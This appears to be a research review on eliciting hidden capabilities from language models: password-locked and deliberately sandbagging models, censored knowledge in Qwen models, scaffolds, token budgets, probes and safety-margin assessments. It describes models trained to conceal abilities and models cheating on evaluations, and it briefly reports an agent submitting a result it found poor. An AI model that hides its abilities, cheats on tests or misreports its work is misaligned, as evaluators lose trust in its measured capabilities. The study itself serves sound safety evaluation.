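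More training can also bring out a hidden ability when a little training does not. Finke and colleagues trained a model not to report hard-to-find security flaws in code, even when prompted or trained further. Ten rounds of prompting by another model did not get it to report any of these flaws. After 64 steps of training on unrelated chat, it reported 3% of them, and after 512 steps it reported 40%.

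The same 64 training steps lowered the original, unlocked model's score from 71% to 32%. Training meant to reveal an ability can thus damage it, and a low score afterwards may be due to that damage.

### From planted abilities to ordinary ones

These experiments show that a little training can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't display. It is less clear how often this would work in an ordinary model, because a planted ability is unusually easy to bring out. The researchers trained the model to produce the strong answers, so it needs only the right phrase to produce them. An ordinary model might be able to state the relevant theorem and do the algebra without ever having combined the two. Training would then have to teach it to combine them, and one demonstration might not be enough.

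A small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues suggests how much the way an ability is hidden matters. They trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to apply simple functions one after another. Some models had the lock from the start of training, while others learned the task first and the lock later. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still few. But even these models had practised the full ability with the password, so the experiment does not cover abilities that a model has never practised as a whole.

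Demonstrations are also a problem, because researchers who hide an ability choose tasks that have good answers, but nobody can write a good answer to an unsolved problem. Li and Liu point out that if the demonstrations contain no examples of the desired behaviour, imitation alone doesn't help the model discover it.

Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be easier to bring out in some respects. Ordinary models haven't been trained to hide most of their abilities, and the obstacle may only be an awkward format, as it largely was with GPT-4o's chess. Roger and Greenblatt consider password-locked models a useful check on methods for finding accidentally hidden abilities, but don't think they represent very well how such abilities come to be hidden.

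A failed attempt to bring out an ability is stronger evidence that the ability is absent if the method works well on natural cases, meaning hidden abilities that researchers didn't plant. Suppose we think a model is as likely to have a hidden ability as not. If a method brings out 95% of hidden abilities and never produces a false success, a failure lowers the probability of a hidden ability from 50% to about 5%. If the method finds only half of them, a failure lowers it to 33%. Experiments with planted abilities can support a figure like 95% for those abilities, but they can't establish the rate for natural ones.

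### Knowledge that developers suppressed

Some models have hidden knowledge that no researcher planted. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tests ways of eliciting this knowledge from two Qwen 3 models. The models often gave false answers on these subjects but occasionally correct ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge. The researchers selected 90 test questions from 960 that GPT-5.2 had generated, and checked the models' answers against more than 1,500 facts.

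Training an 8-billion-parameter model to be honest about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts it revealed across ten answers to each question from 26% to 73%. The training data contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, so the additional facts must have come from what the model already knew.

Two methods also worked well without training: dropping the chat template and having the model continue a text in which an "unbiased AI" was about to answer, and putting 16 earlier questions and answers in the prompt. Even ordinary chat on unrelated subjects helped, perhaps because the censorship training had mainly covered the start of a conversation. The two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

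These results suggest that success with planted abilities is not due only to the password. But this is also a favourable case, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. They took their list of facts from another model, GPT-4.1 mini, so they don't know how many of those facts the Qwen model learned. The 27% that it never revealed may still be hidden, or the model may never have learned them.

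## How large is the gap between what ordinary models show and what they can do?

Nobody knows the best score an ordinary model could reach, so researchers can only measure how much its score rises when they give it better prompts, tools, more compute or further training. The rise depends heavily on the starting point. An assistant that can already use tools seems to gain little from a more elaborate program around it, but it can gain a lot on hard problems from a larger token budget. Models also hold some facts that almost never appear in their answers.

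### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such improvements into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a higher score once it has a new tool or prompt. If a model without the tool or prompt would need an amount C′ to reach that score, then

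compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that, on that test, the improvement is worth as much as training with five times the computing.

Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results to calculate the gains from fine-tuning as well as from prompts, tools and scaffolds. (A scaffold is a program that carries out the actions a model chooses and returns the results, so that the model can work in steps.) Most of the figures are minimums, because they come from cases where a small model with one of these improvements beat a larger model without it.

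| Improvement | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | Over 20 | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | Over 9 | 10 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | School mathematics | Over 26 | 200 times |
| An agent scaffold | Programming | Over 10 | About 80 times |
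| Instruction tuning and RLHF (InstructGPT) | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | Unchanged |

Where a method needed extra training, this typically took less than 1% as much computing as the original training. However, some methods greatly increased the computing needed to produce each answer.

The unit can be misleading. The InstructGPT figure is based on people's preferences between answers, which RLHF optimises, and the same training brought no gain on many standard language tests. A figure can also be huge simply because extra pretraining barely helps on the test being used. Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to one mathematics model's results and got a figure of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers, but they considered some of these estimates implausibly high. They also doubt that gains multiply when a developer combines several methods.

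These figures are out of date because assistants now have many of the improvements built in. A model that reasons step by step by default gains little from a prompt that tells it to.

### What a better scaffold adds

METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured the gains from post-training and from scaffolds on the same 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server or answering a hard science question using the web. In a simple scaffold, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks and the GPT-4 assistant that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced an increase of about the same size.

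METR then tried to improve on the simple scaffold. The most elaborate version had more tools and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. At each step, GPT-4 proposed eight actions and the scaffold carried out the one with the highest predicted rating. The score rose from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so testing a model with an unsuitable scaffold can underestimate what it can do.

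The 5% probably understates what the base model can do, because METR spent only a day or two on the prompt, which included an example of an agent at work. Still, with that amount of effort, the assistant was far more capable than the base model at tasks of this kind. People who think post-training mainly weakens a model would expect the opposite.

Commercial scaffolds have become far more sophisticated since then. METR (2026) compared two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with its own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR then recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results to see how far chance could explain a difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples.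 GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex in only 14.5%, which suggests that Codex was slightly worse but does not establish it.

Some failures look like assistant habits in the wrong setting. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work with a short report to a user who did not exist, including offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." Claude Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan to the end, found the result was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes to the prompts, such as telling agents not to give up early, could moderately improve performance.

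*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that scaffolds like these, rather than better models, produced much of the practical progress in AI programming between April and December 2025. METR's comparison is evidence against this for work that a model does alone. But programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes, and a scaffold could help them a great deal without lengthening the time horizon.

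New models made a much larger difference than new scaffolds in METR's test. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

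Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Low scores on these tasks are harder to interpret than a failed program, because the models may lack the judgement or nobody may have found a good way to bring it out. When a computer can check the result, developers can train a model on the task or have it try until it succeeds. Neither is easy when experts have to judge every attempt.

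### Larger token budgets

Even a well-designed scaffold can stop a model too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) liken testing a model with a small token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The researchers, mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave recent models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. They raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

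A model cannot read millions of tokens at once, so the scaffold replaced the earlier part of a long attempt with the model's own summary of it. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In one version of the test, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer, while in the other it reported whether the answer was right, and the model could keep trying until it got one right.

The larger budgets substantially raised scores on both of these tests, on cybersecurity tasks, and on TerminalBench, where a model works through a computer's command line. Scores on other benchmarks rose less. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a fixed small budget may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

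The best way to use the tokens depended on the task. Separate attempts worked best for questions that a model can answer from scratch each time, and worst for tasks such as repairing software, where the environment keeps the model's earlier changes. Letting the model resubmit helped on every benchmark, and telling it whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a software benchmark.

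That feedback also makes some scores hard to apply to ordinary use. If each new answer has a 1% chance of being right, a model that can submit 999 answers and is told when one is correct will almost certainly succeed. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give that feedback, so such a score measures the model together with a checker. The FrontierMath results are less certain than the rest because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems.

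More tokens help until a model runs out of useful things to try. Claude Opus 4.5 had probably reached that point in METR's comparison of scaffolds, where raising its budget in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. This need not contradict the results above, because 8 million tokens was already far above the usual budget for most of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used.

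### Facts that models recognise but do not produce

Extra attempts don't help if none of them gives the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. They used about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as who wrote a particular book or married a particular person. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing.

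They measure knowledge by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Each correct answer forms a pair with each incorrect one, and

K = number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / number of pairs

Some scores use only the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or the probability that it says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions. If the probe's K is clearly higher than that of every output-based score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

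One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma's probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly. Asking it whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

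On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best score based on output (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was fairly good at judging answers when asked directly. Asking a model to check a candidate answer can therefore reveal some of the knowledge missing from its own answers.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would have had about a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that, and ordinary sampling would not find them in practice.

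This knowledge is difficult to use, much as a person may be able to pick a name from a list but not recall it. When the models always chose their most probable token, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but adding it requires already knowing it.

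The probe may also overstate the models' knowledge. Its correct training examples were the models' most probable answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces odder text. The probe could have learned partly to prefer ordinary-looking names to strange ones. That would not explain why it ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", but it could explain some of its other successes. Gekhman and colleagues did not test base models, so their results don't show whether post-training hid any of these facts.

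### Labels that agree with one another

Training a probe requires questions with known answers, as does ordinary fine-tuning. Good answers are scarce for tasks that people find hard to judge. Weak-to-strong generalisation was an early sign, in 2023, that a strong model might learn adequately from poor answers.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no outside labels. It searches for a set of labels in which a model can predict each one from the others. In the version for large datasets, a pretrained model first labels every example, and a program removes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labeled correct. The program then divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels from all the other groups, has that copy relabel the group, and removes any new contradictions.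 Finally, it trains the model on the combined labels and repeats the process.

A model that can tell true statements from false ones should easily predict a truthful set of labels, because they all follow one rule it has already learned. Random mistakes follow no rule and tend to disappear as each group is relabelled. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this more precise in terms of compression, where the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model. The paper argues that preferring short descriptions prevents overfitting in the same way as other forms of regularisation.

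According to the same paper, this method and several related ones have matched fine-tuning on ground-truth labels. Those are harder to match than labels from ordinary human raters, which contain mistakes. If a model does as well with its own labels as with correct ones, it can't have learned much from the correct ones that it didn't already know.

The match does not hold for every task. Power sampling, a related method, did well on easier mathematics but recovered none of the gain from reinforcement learning on AIME. Agreement also does not guarantee truth. Labels that marked every confident statement as true would be easy to predict too, and so would labels that repeated a common misconception. The method is best at bringing out a distinction that the model already draws clearly, and without some correct answers to check against, nobody can be sure which distinction the method has found.

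### Allowing for the gap in risk assessments

Elicitation matters most when a developer has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A test shows what the model can do with the methods that the testers tried, and

best score with the methods tried ≤ best score with any method

Trying another method can raise the best result found so far but never lower it. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers missed the right prompt or stopped too soon. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best available methods and treating even those results as a lower bound.

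The bound holds only if the scores are sound. A model can score too high by cheating, by guessing or because the answers were in its training data, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. METR uses software to scan attempts for cheating, and people review what it flags. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

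Measured capability also depends on which version is tested. A test of GPT-4's base model alone would have missed most of what the assistant could do as an agent. Later versions of the same assistant can differ too. In 2026, Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's long cybersecurity exercises, so an assessment based only on the older version would have been too low.

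Further training can reveal more of a model's capability, but outside testers often have limited means of doing it. In 2024, METR could fine-tune OpenAI's models only through OpenAI's own service, and it warned that someone with full access to the weights might get substantially stronger results. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the measured capabilities misleading, and became more confident in the results after seeing the answers. Those answers are useful evidence, but they depend on the developer's candour.

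Because no set of tests is complete, assessments need a safety margin. METR gave two reasons for one in 2024: the developer may improve the model before the next assessment, and outsiders may improve a stolen copy. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, included an early example. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it reached the threshold for concern if it passed half of the tasks. A model with a 10% success rate has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts.

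A margin can also cover models that don't exist yet. In its assessment of GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be such an increment, and estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350. If horizons double every four months, as they did in METR's original chart, the top of that range is only about four and a half months of progress beyond the estimate.
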